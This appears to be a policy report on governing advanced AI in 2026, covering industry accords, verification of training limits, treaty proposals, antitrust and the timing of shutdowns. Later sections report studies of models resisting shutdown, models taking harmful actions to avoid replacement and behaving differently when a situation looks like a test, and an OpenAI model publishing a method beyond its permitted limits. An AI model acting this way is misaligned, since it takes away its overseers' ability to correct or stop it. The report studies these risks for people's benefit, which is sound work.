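The Next Web reported that Politico published the confidential text of Anthropic's own draft on 16 October, and that safety advocates, who might have been expected to support it, called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under the draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government would have to show a court that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk before blocking it. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) had reported that Amodei supported giving the government power to block such models.

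The requirement to show an imminent risk matters because warning signs are often ambiguous. OpenAI staff saw an alarm during cyberattack tests but let the tests continue, and the company began to shut them down three weeks later. A government lawyer with the same evidence would probably have struggled to persuade a judge that catastrophe was imminent. But a lower standard would let officials block a company's model for weak or political reasons, and Anthropic had just spent months fighting sanctions that a judge found to be retaliation. Anthropic also said that the draft's wording on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

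In November Amodei outlined five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI systems that improve their successors, and pacing. The first three would mainly help outsiders check what companies do. The last two would slow companies down, so it matters most that those two apply to every competitor.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name reflects an order Trump signed the same day, which replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage (The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026)).

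The text, which Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes at length, asks each company for four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and ensure that it does not hack into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff repair any faults.
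- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes the same assessment.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Unlike Article 14, the Accord covers training as well as finished products. It addresses verification and correction, but none of its four layers requires a company to refuse to build a system or to shut one down. The Accord also doesn't limit how fast anyone may develop AI. The companies agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, and accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

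Trump called the Accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The Accord creates no new legal requirements (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Vice President JD Vance said the same day that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

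A company that publicly signed the Accord will find it harder to explain why it has no outside auditor, and a later law could adopt the Accord's four layers almost unchanged. But a signatory that appoints a lenient auditor saves time and faces no penalty, so careful signatories remain at a disadvantage.

### How rivals could check on each other

Three methods could show whether a developer is keeping an agreement, but each would reveal something the developer or its government would rather keep secret.

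| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | What it may expose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Embedded evaluators | Skipped tests, ignored alarms, and training that starts before the required checks | Work that managers hide, and projects at companies that have not let evaluators in | Training methods, unreleased models and security weaknesses |
| Records of chip use | Training runs larger than the company declared | Chips that nobody declared, and better methods that need fewer chips | How a company trains its models and how much computing power it can spare |
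| Inspection of data centres | Missing or undeclared chips | What the chips are computing, unless inspectors also have the records | The layout and power supply of sites that an enemy might want to attack |

Embedded evaluators see the most because they work inside the company. Amodei wants them to examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished product. Such an evaluator at OpenAI might have connected what one team saw in May with the system failure that another team repaired in July.

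Anthropic and OpenAI had begun working with embedded evaluators by the end of November. Both programmes are voluntary and only a few weeks old. Their hardest test will come when an evaluator wants to publish a finding that the company would prefer to keep private.

Inspectors could check a company's AI training from records of chip use, without reading the company's documents. In a method the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023, each chip regularly stores a short digital fingerprint of the model it is training. The company later gives inspectors an account of its training runs. The inspectors check that the fingerprints match the account, and repeat small parts of the training to confirm that the account is genuine.

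Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a company used 1% of a large data centre's chips for a secret run, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), however many chips the site contained. Sampling would not detect chips in a building that the inspectors don't know about.

It can also be hard to tell what a chip is doing. Inspectors would first want to know whether it is training a new model or running an existing one for customers. But reinforcement learning, a form of training, looks much like serving customers because the model produces enormous numbers of trial answers.

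Data-centre inspections are best at finding large projects. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the size at which SB 53 begins to apply, would take about 26,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running for 90 days at half their maximum speed. The chips alone would draw about 18 megawatts, which is hard to hide from satellites and electricity records. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would need only 260 chips, which would draw about 0.18 megawatts and fit in an ordinary commercial building.

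Compliance with arms control limits was easier to verify than compliance with limits on AI training would be. The START treaty of 1991 limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 6,000 deployed warheads each, on 1,600 missiles and bombers, and inspectors could count these. Counting chips would not show whether a developer had trained a forbidden model, because the same chips can be used for permitted work such as weather forecasting.

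The best check would show a rival only whether a company had kept the agreement. Based on the model by Armstrong and colleagues, inspectors who also revealed that a competitor was only weeks behind could make the race worse if the agreement later collapsed.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI but have not agreed to check on each other. After President Xi visited Washington in September, the White House announced a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. China's State Council confirmed the same terms the next day, but used "AI" where the Americans wrote "super intelligence" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)).

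These commitments take up three sentences in each government's statement. Neither statement defines an incident, sets a deadline for reporting one, or offers access to data centres or models. Before the summit, economic officials had discussed sharing information about risks and giving early warnings, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The two armed forces separately agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible (Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026)).

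If an AI system escaped from an American laboratory and attacked Chinese networks, a quick call on the hotline might persuade Beijing that the attack was an accident. But the call would come after the escape, and nothing in the agreement makes it safer for either country to slow AI development beforehand. The two presidents also seem to see the problem differently. Xi said AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it threatens humanity (Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026)).

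### A proposed agreement to halt superintelligence

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) describe a much stronger arrangement in detail. They think that nobody should build superintelligence until researchers know how to align it, which could take decades.

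The United States and China would lead a coalition and enforce limits on training:

| Training run | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | The coalition must approve and monitor it |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |

The upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is low. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, took about four times that much to train. People could keep using existing models, but a company could not train a new one on that scale.

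To enforce these limits, governments would find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence work and whistleblowers, and track new ones from the factory. This is feasible because only a few companies can make advanced AI chips. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored site. Inspectors would have continuous physical access until engineers developed tamper-resistant devices to do some of the monitoring.

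The 16-chip limit fits the limits on training. Running at half their maximum speed, 16 H100s would take about 15 days to perform 10²² FLOP, so somebody could secretly carry out a run that should have been monitored. But the same chips would take about four years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. To finish sooner, a cheat would have to gather many more chips, which the monitoring is designed to detect.

Better training methods would weaken these limits over time. If the computing power needed to reach a given capability fell by two-thirds each year (an invented rate), after three years a permitted training run could achieve what now takes 27 times as much computing power. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or would help people evade the checks. This ban may be the hardest part to enforce, since researchers can come up with new methods without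 buying chips.

They admit that the agreement would have major drawbacks. It would give up useful AI capabilities and America's technological lead, impose losses on companies and investors, risk leaking secrets to inspectors, and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They think that the technical measures would work if governments adopted them today, but that the political will to do so does not yet exist.

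*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text from If Anyone Builds It, shows how an international agency could use these powers. A developer would submit its training code before a monitored run and give the agency's staff supervised access to its data. The agency would have 30 days to object to a proposed run, and the run would count as approved if the agency neither objected nor asked for more time. If the agency saw worrying behaviour, it could order the developer to pause. This is the only proposal here that gives an outside body a clear power to shut down training because of what a model does before its release.

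### Competition law

Companies that agree to slow down together may be breaking American competition law, which forbids agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to delay better products could look like a cartel. Customers and competitors who prove that such an agreement harmed them can claim three times their losses.

Good intentions may not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered a professional engineering society's rule against members competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The court ruled that the law does not allow a restraint to be defended on the grounds that competition itself is unsafe. AI companies that justified a joint pause by citing the dangers of their race would be making a similar argument.

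An article in Lawfare argues that legal uncertainty already discourages AI companies from working together on safety. One leading developer quoted in the article expects it would slow down or pause if others near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". A company can usually announce such a policy by itself, because it has made no agreement with its rivals. The legal risk grows when rivals negotiate the terms and exchange information to check that everyone has stopped.

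*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal for frontier developers, describes four ways to organise a pause. Developers could act voluntarily under public pressure, sign a collective agreement, or appoint a single auditor whose findings would trigger a pause for all of them, or the law could require them to test their models and stop if they found dangerous capabilities. The collective agreement and the shared auditor create the most difficulty under competition law. A legal requirement largely avoids this problem, because companies that obey a law have not formed a cartel. Congress could also exempt safety agreements from competition law, but a voluntary document such as the White House Accord cannot.

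### Capture, cheating and outsiders

Common rules can also end up serving the companies they are meant to restrain. Karpf asks who would pay embedded evaluators. He notes that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and argues that an evaluator earning a fifth of that would eventually apply for one. If evaluators earned as much as the staff, he says, the money would probably come from the company's investors. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron before the energy company collapsed. He also quotes a critic, SE Gyges, who writes that METR "is not meaningfully independent" and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke.

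A government that chose, paid and protected the evaluators could solve much of this problem. Rules can also favour large companies because the cost of complying takes a smaller share of their revenue. A $10 million audit takes 0.1% of revenue at a company that earns $10 billion, but 10% at one that earns $100 million. SB 53 partly avoids this by placing its heavier duties on large developers. Karpf is right that Amodei's proposals tend to suit Anthropic, but a speed limit would probably hurt the leading company more than most.

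Checks can deter cheating without catching every case. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a developer got 3 if both paused, 4 if it alone continued and 1 if both continued. If a developer continues in secret and its rival resumes work on finding out, the cheating developer's expected payoff is 4 − 3d, where d is the chance of discovery. That is less than 3 when d is above one third, so a moderately good inspection system could be enough. But the threat to resume is useless if a secret project could win the race before anyone found it.

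Small violations would be very hard to rule out. In a world with 10 million H100s, a 90-day training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would need 260 of them, or about one in 38,000, and no count of chips is that accurate. A run a hundred times larger would need 26,000, or one in 385. Verification is therefore better at catching a government or company trying to overtake the frontier than one slightly exceeding a strict limit.

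Some countries would stay outside any agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but did not enforce the limits elsewhere, the next competitor would probably take a couple of years to catch up. Scher and colleagues expect the two powers to bring in other states by offering security and access to AI, and by imposing sanctions if necessary.

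The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* doubts that countries will cooperate with rules that richer countries wrote without them. The objection is to Amodei's plan, which begins with democracies, but countries could resist a system designed in Washington and Beijing for the same reason.

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a mixed precedent. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined it, North Korea left it, and all four have nuclear weapons. Yet without the treaty, more countries would probably have them. An AI agreement with a few countries outside it could have a similar effect and give safety researchers an extra year or two. MIRI's researchers would not be satisfied with that, because they think a single misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone, whichever country built it.

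## Whether a late decision to stop would still work

A developer that fears falling behind can plan to race now and stop later, if its system turns out to be dangerous. The plan costs nothing until somebody finds a serious fault. It works only if people can find the fault, decide what to do and do it before the effects become irreversible:

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time until the effects are irreversible

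Suppose staff need 10 days to notice a fault, 7 to decide to shut the system down and 3 to carry out the shutdown, and the effects become irreversible after 30 days. They finish on day 20, with 10 days to spare. If faster progress in AI cuts the 30 days to 15, the same staff finish five days too late. Halving the detection time would still not be enough, because they would finish on day 15, just as the effects become irreversible.

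In practice nobody knows the deadline. If it is equally likely to fall at any time between day 10 and day 50, staff who finish on day 20 succeed 75% of the time. If faster progress moves that range to days 5 through 25, they succeed 25% of the time.

Seven days may also be too little time to decide to stop. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI took 22 days to start a shutdown after an alarm. Competition can lengthen this step, because leaders who expect to fall behind competitors will want stronger evidence before they act.

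### Published weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights loses the ability to withdraw the model almost immediately, because nobody can recall the copies that people download. The developer can release a corrected version, but anyone who prefers the faulty one can keep it. Users can also retrain a model to stop refusing harmful requests, which researchers have repeatedly done at little cost. The developer therefore has to find any serious fault before publication.

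Published ideas are just as hard to recall. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that was supposed to share its results only inside the company but posted a new training method to a public contest. Contestants try to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other contestants had already read it. Six successive record entries credited the method, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. This did no harm, but OpenAI could not have recalled a dangerous method either.

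Publishing weights has advantages for control too. Outside researchers can look for faults that the developer missed, and a hospital that runs its own copy keeps its service if a supplier closes. A developer can keep some of these benefits by first offering a model through its own servers for several months, when it can still take the model offline, and then publishing the weights. A company that competes by giving its models away may not want to wait that long if a rival is about to publish.

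### Dependence

Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* describes a hypothetical chief executive whose competitors use AI to make faster and better decisions. The executive has to use AI too, cannot follow how it reaches its results, and eventually only approves what it proposes. The company then depends on the system, like the hospital that let its manual scheduling lapse.

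Suppose a city uses AI to process welfare claims, and a fault would do 50 units of harm if the system kept running. In the first year most of the old staff are still there, so a shutdown would do only 10 units of harm, and officials choose it. Five years later the staff have gone, and a shutdown would do 200 units of harm because thousands of families would be left without money. Officials can still shut the system down, but that would now do more harm than leaving it running. They could hire and train new staff first, but if that took 90 days, they would miss a 30-day deadline.

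A widely used product can do a lot of harm even when its maker corrects it quickly. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update and withdrew it 78 minutes later. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, many of which technicians had to repair by hand, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over the following days. People recovered, partly because they still knew how the machines worked and still had the older software.

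An organisation can preserve its ability to stop using an AI system by keeping a second supplier, practising shutdowns and retaining people who can do the work without it. These precautions cost money every year and may go unused for a decade, so a competitor without them can charge less. A rule requiring hospitals or power companies to keep fallbacks would remove that advantage.

### Loss of skill

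People who supervise an AI system need to know the work well enough to see when the system is wrong. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that they keep this knowledge through practice, which they lose when the system does the work. A lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts may lose the ability to notice a missing clause. The essay also cites flight-simulator studies in which pilots made errors about 55% of the time when an automated aid misled them, although they had the information to catch the mistake.

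Those studies are old, and they show that people trust machines too much, which is different from losing a skill. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) provides more direct evidence, from four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. When doctors worked without the AI, they found at least one growth of the relevant kind in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. Doctors and patients were not assigned at random, so something else that changed at the same time may explain the drop.

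Supervisors who lose skill take longer to detect faults. Suppose they review a system once a week. If they have a 70% chance of spotting a fault at each review, they take 10 days on average to find it. If that chance falls to 35%, they take 20 days on average. Another 7 days to decide and 3 to act would use up the whole 30 days.

Other AI systems can do some of the checking, and may do it better than a tired person. But somebody still has to judge whether the checking system is right, which takes the same skill. The World Economic Forum essay suggests regular practice without AI, as pilots practise flying without the autopilot.

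### Automated AI research

Automated AI research could shorten the deadline, because each generation of systems may build the next one faster. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, the safety researcher Christiano (2026) sees a "meaningful risk" that rapid acceleration will lead to irreversible loss of control in the very near term. His forecast for full automation ranges from several months to several years.

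The most detailed evidence on whether this acceleration has begun comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026. They examined internal data on computing power, staffing and model performance, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

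The estimate depends on how METR analyses the data. The table applies figures from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) to the invented 30-day deadline, on the assumption that the deadline shrinks in proportion to the pace of progress.

| METR's result | Pace compared with the earlier period | What becomes of 30 days | Are 20 days enough? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
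| Lowest, across different methods | 1.1 times | 27 days | Yes |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times | 21 days | Barely |
| Main measurement | 1.9 times | 16 days | No |
| Highest, across different methods | 2.9 times | 10 days | No |

Some deadlines would not shrink in this way. Faster AI research does not reduce the time thieves need to copy a file, for example. The assumption fits best where the danger comes from the next model, which arrives sooner when research accelerates.

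Outsiders cannot fully check METR's conclusion. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This motive is reasonable, but it means competition has kept the public from seeing much of the evidence about how little time may be left.

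METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded that Anthropic had passed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. If experts can recognise a warning sign only months later, much of the time it was supposed to provide has already passed.

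Google DeepMind gave a different account of its own work. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) listed among its main findings that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and that AI had automated some parts of the research while people remained involved. Yet on 29 November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) adds that AI writes more than 75% of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still need repeated guidance or contributions from people.

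These statements can all be true. Kavukcuoglu may have been describing more recent progress than the October report covered. Also, if AI makes writing code ten times as fast, a project in which coding is a fifth of the work becomes only about 1.2 times as fast, and one in which it is half the work becomes about 1.8 times as fast. The share of code that AI writes is therefore a poor measure of acceleration. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) gives a figure of over 90% for Anthropic, which is not far from Google's. Yet outside evaluators found a large speed-up at Anthropic, while Google found none at its own lab.

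Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for research adds some time for detection, but it would not cover even the 20 days in the example.

### Handing over decisions without any single failure

Each case so far has involved a fault that somebody could find. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control even if no AI system ever malfunctioned or rebelled.

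Institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People therefore have influence even when they have no formal say, because they can strike, leave or refuse an order. If AI does the work, institutions can ignore people with much less harm to themselves.

Competition then pushes each institution to rely less on people. A company that insists on human managers may lose to one that does not, and an army that waits for human decisions may lose to a faster enemy. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, as some oil-rich states do today. These changes reinforce each other. For example, companies that profit from automation can lobby the government to remove rules that require human decisions, and can pay for media that make the change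 seem normal.

Suppose that every quarter a company hands AI 5% of the decisions its people still make. After five years, people make only about 36% of the decisions they used to make, though no single quarter would have looked alarming. The timing condition is hard to apply here because the fault doesn't begin on a particular day and nobody has the job of stopping it.

Replies to *Gradual Disempowerment* disagree about whether better-behaved AI would solve the problem. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (2025), largely accepts the argument and thinks gradual disempowerment would be the normal result even if developers learned to align AI with its users. A common reply is that people with aligned AI could ask it to warn them and protect their interests. Kulveit answers in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025) that such replies tend to move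 the hard part somewhere else. An honest adviser could tell a company's directors that they were losing control, but the directors might still continue if the alternative was bankruptcy.

Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as a normal technology suggests another objection, which is that if AI takes decades to spread through the economy, voters and courts have time to notice what people are losing, and legislatures have time to pass laws that bind every competitor. People would also still own the companies and elect the governments. Kulveit and colleagues rely on theory and historical comparisons, so they show how people could lose control but not how likely that is. Their argument is strongest where institutions that keep people in charge would lose out to rivals, and weaker where a law can protect all such institutions.

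### Whether models accept being shut down

A late stop would also fail if a model prevented it. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), of the nonprofit Palisade Research, gave models simple tasks and arranged for a shutdown before the models had finished. Several leading models of the time sometimes interfered with the shutdown, even when instructed not to. In some versions of the test, they did so up to 97% of the time.

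Researchers disagree about what this shows. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, argued in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* that the models had received two conflicting instructions, to finish the task and to allow the shutdown. The models they tested complied when told clearly that the shutdown came first. On this view, the models were trying to be useful rather than to survive. Palisade's researchers also found that wording mattered a great deal, but clearer instructions did not eliminate the behaviour in every model they tested.

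A model that blocks a shutdown to finish its work is as hard to stop as one that does so to preserve itself, so the motive may matter less than it seems when developers try to stop a model. It does matter for correction, because developers can fix an ambiguous instruction much more easily than an unwanted goal.

A second dispute is about how realistic the tests are. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) placed 16 models in invented companies, where some of them took harmful actions to avoid being replaced. The researchers deliberately left the models few good alternatives, so the results are a poor guide to how often this would happen in ordinary use. But Claude Opus 4 behaved badly in 55% of the runs where it described the situation as real, and in only 6.5% of those where it described it as a test. If models behave better when a situation looks like a test, reassuring results may be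 misleading too.

All these models are more than a year old, and developers have since trained newer ones to behave better. The tests also measured whether a model tried to resist, in settings that made resistance possible. They do not show that a model could stop an operator from turning off the hardware.

### Whether to give AI authority at all

In November 2026, AI leaders argued about whether people should want to keep the power to overrule a superintelligent system. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to such systems, and in many cases should. Their reasoning resembles a common argument for self-driving cars. If statistics show that a machine makes fewer fatal mistakes than people do, requiring a human driver leads to more deaths.

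Mills cited several of Amodei's remarks. In February, Amodei had said of life-critical cases that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He had also argued that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first, in which case competition would directly cause a transfer of authority. But he had also said that there would be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

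Amodei rejected the report the same day, but Axios stood by it. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, explains that Amodei distinguished between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. Amodei also said that AI should not build its successors without adequate human supervision.

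His rivals publicly took a similar position. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman called the idea terrible. Altman and Greg Brockman went further on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which supported limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Amodei accused unnamed executives of using phrases like "human control and agency" for commercial advantage while building much the same products. All of these companies sell systems that take over more and more decisions, so their statements are weak evidence of where they would stop.

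Amodei's distinction is clear for one car but less clear for a whole society. If AI completes every task in a tax office, it may decide how the law works in practice even though nobody voted to let it govern. It also matters a great deal whether people can take that authority back. A city can withdraw self-driving cars after a bad month if people still know how to drive.

Many people in the industry seem to expect humans to hand control to AI, without wanting it to happen. Dean Ball, who leads work on long-term strategy at OpenAI, calls this a "silent consensus". "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable," he said in a lecture quoted in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who did not want AI to rule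 but thought nobody could now stop superintelligence. One anecdote cannot show how common this view is. If it is common, it could weaken the power to refuse before any technical obstacle does, because people rarely prepare to stop something they think is inevitable.

### The case for correcting problems along the way

Many engineers would say developers don't have to choose between stopping now and stopping too late. They can release a system to a few users, watch it closely, fix what goes wrong and then release it more widely, keeping each stage small enough to undo. Commercial aviation became very safe partly because investigators studied each accident and manufacturers and airlines then changed their aircraft and procedures.

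OpenAI's experience with its long-running model supports this approach. Staff discovered the model's faults only by using it. After pausing access, they built a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions, because steps that look harmless individually can add up to something nobody would approve. The monitor can pause the model and alert the user. When staff replayed a small set of earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and staff judged the missed ones minor. OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do.

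If that is right, a developer that used a model carefully would learn faster than one that waited to find every fault before using it. Small failures also make later decisions faster, because staff have already practised a shutdown and agreed on what counts as a warning. In the example, a company that cut detection from 10 days to 5 and its decision from 7 days to 1 would finish on day 9, within even a 15-day deadline.

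However, OpenAI published this account on 20 July, one day after it began shutting down the tests that had led to the Hugging Face incident. One team had learned from a small failure while another had still not noticed a larger one, and such lessons help only if they reach the people running the next test.

Small trials can also miss rare faults. If a fault appears once in 10,000 tasks, a trial of 1,000 tasks has about a 10% chance of revealing it, and a developer needs about 30,000 tasks for a 95% chance. Even a large trial can miss a fault if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, or if the fault appears only when many copies work together.

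Staged release works best when the first failure is likely to be small and the developer can return to an earlier version. It works less well for published weights, and for a model that is already helping to build its successor. If that model turns out to be faulty, the developer also has to check everything it contributed to. If a proper trial takes 60 days and the developer starts training a new model every 45 days, each model will help to build the next one before its own trial is finished.
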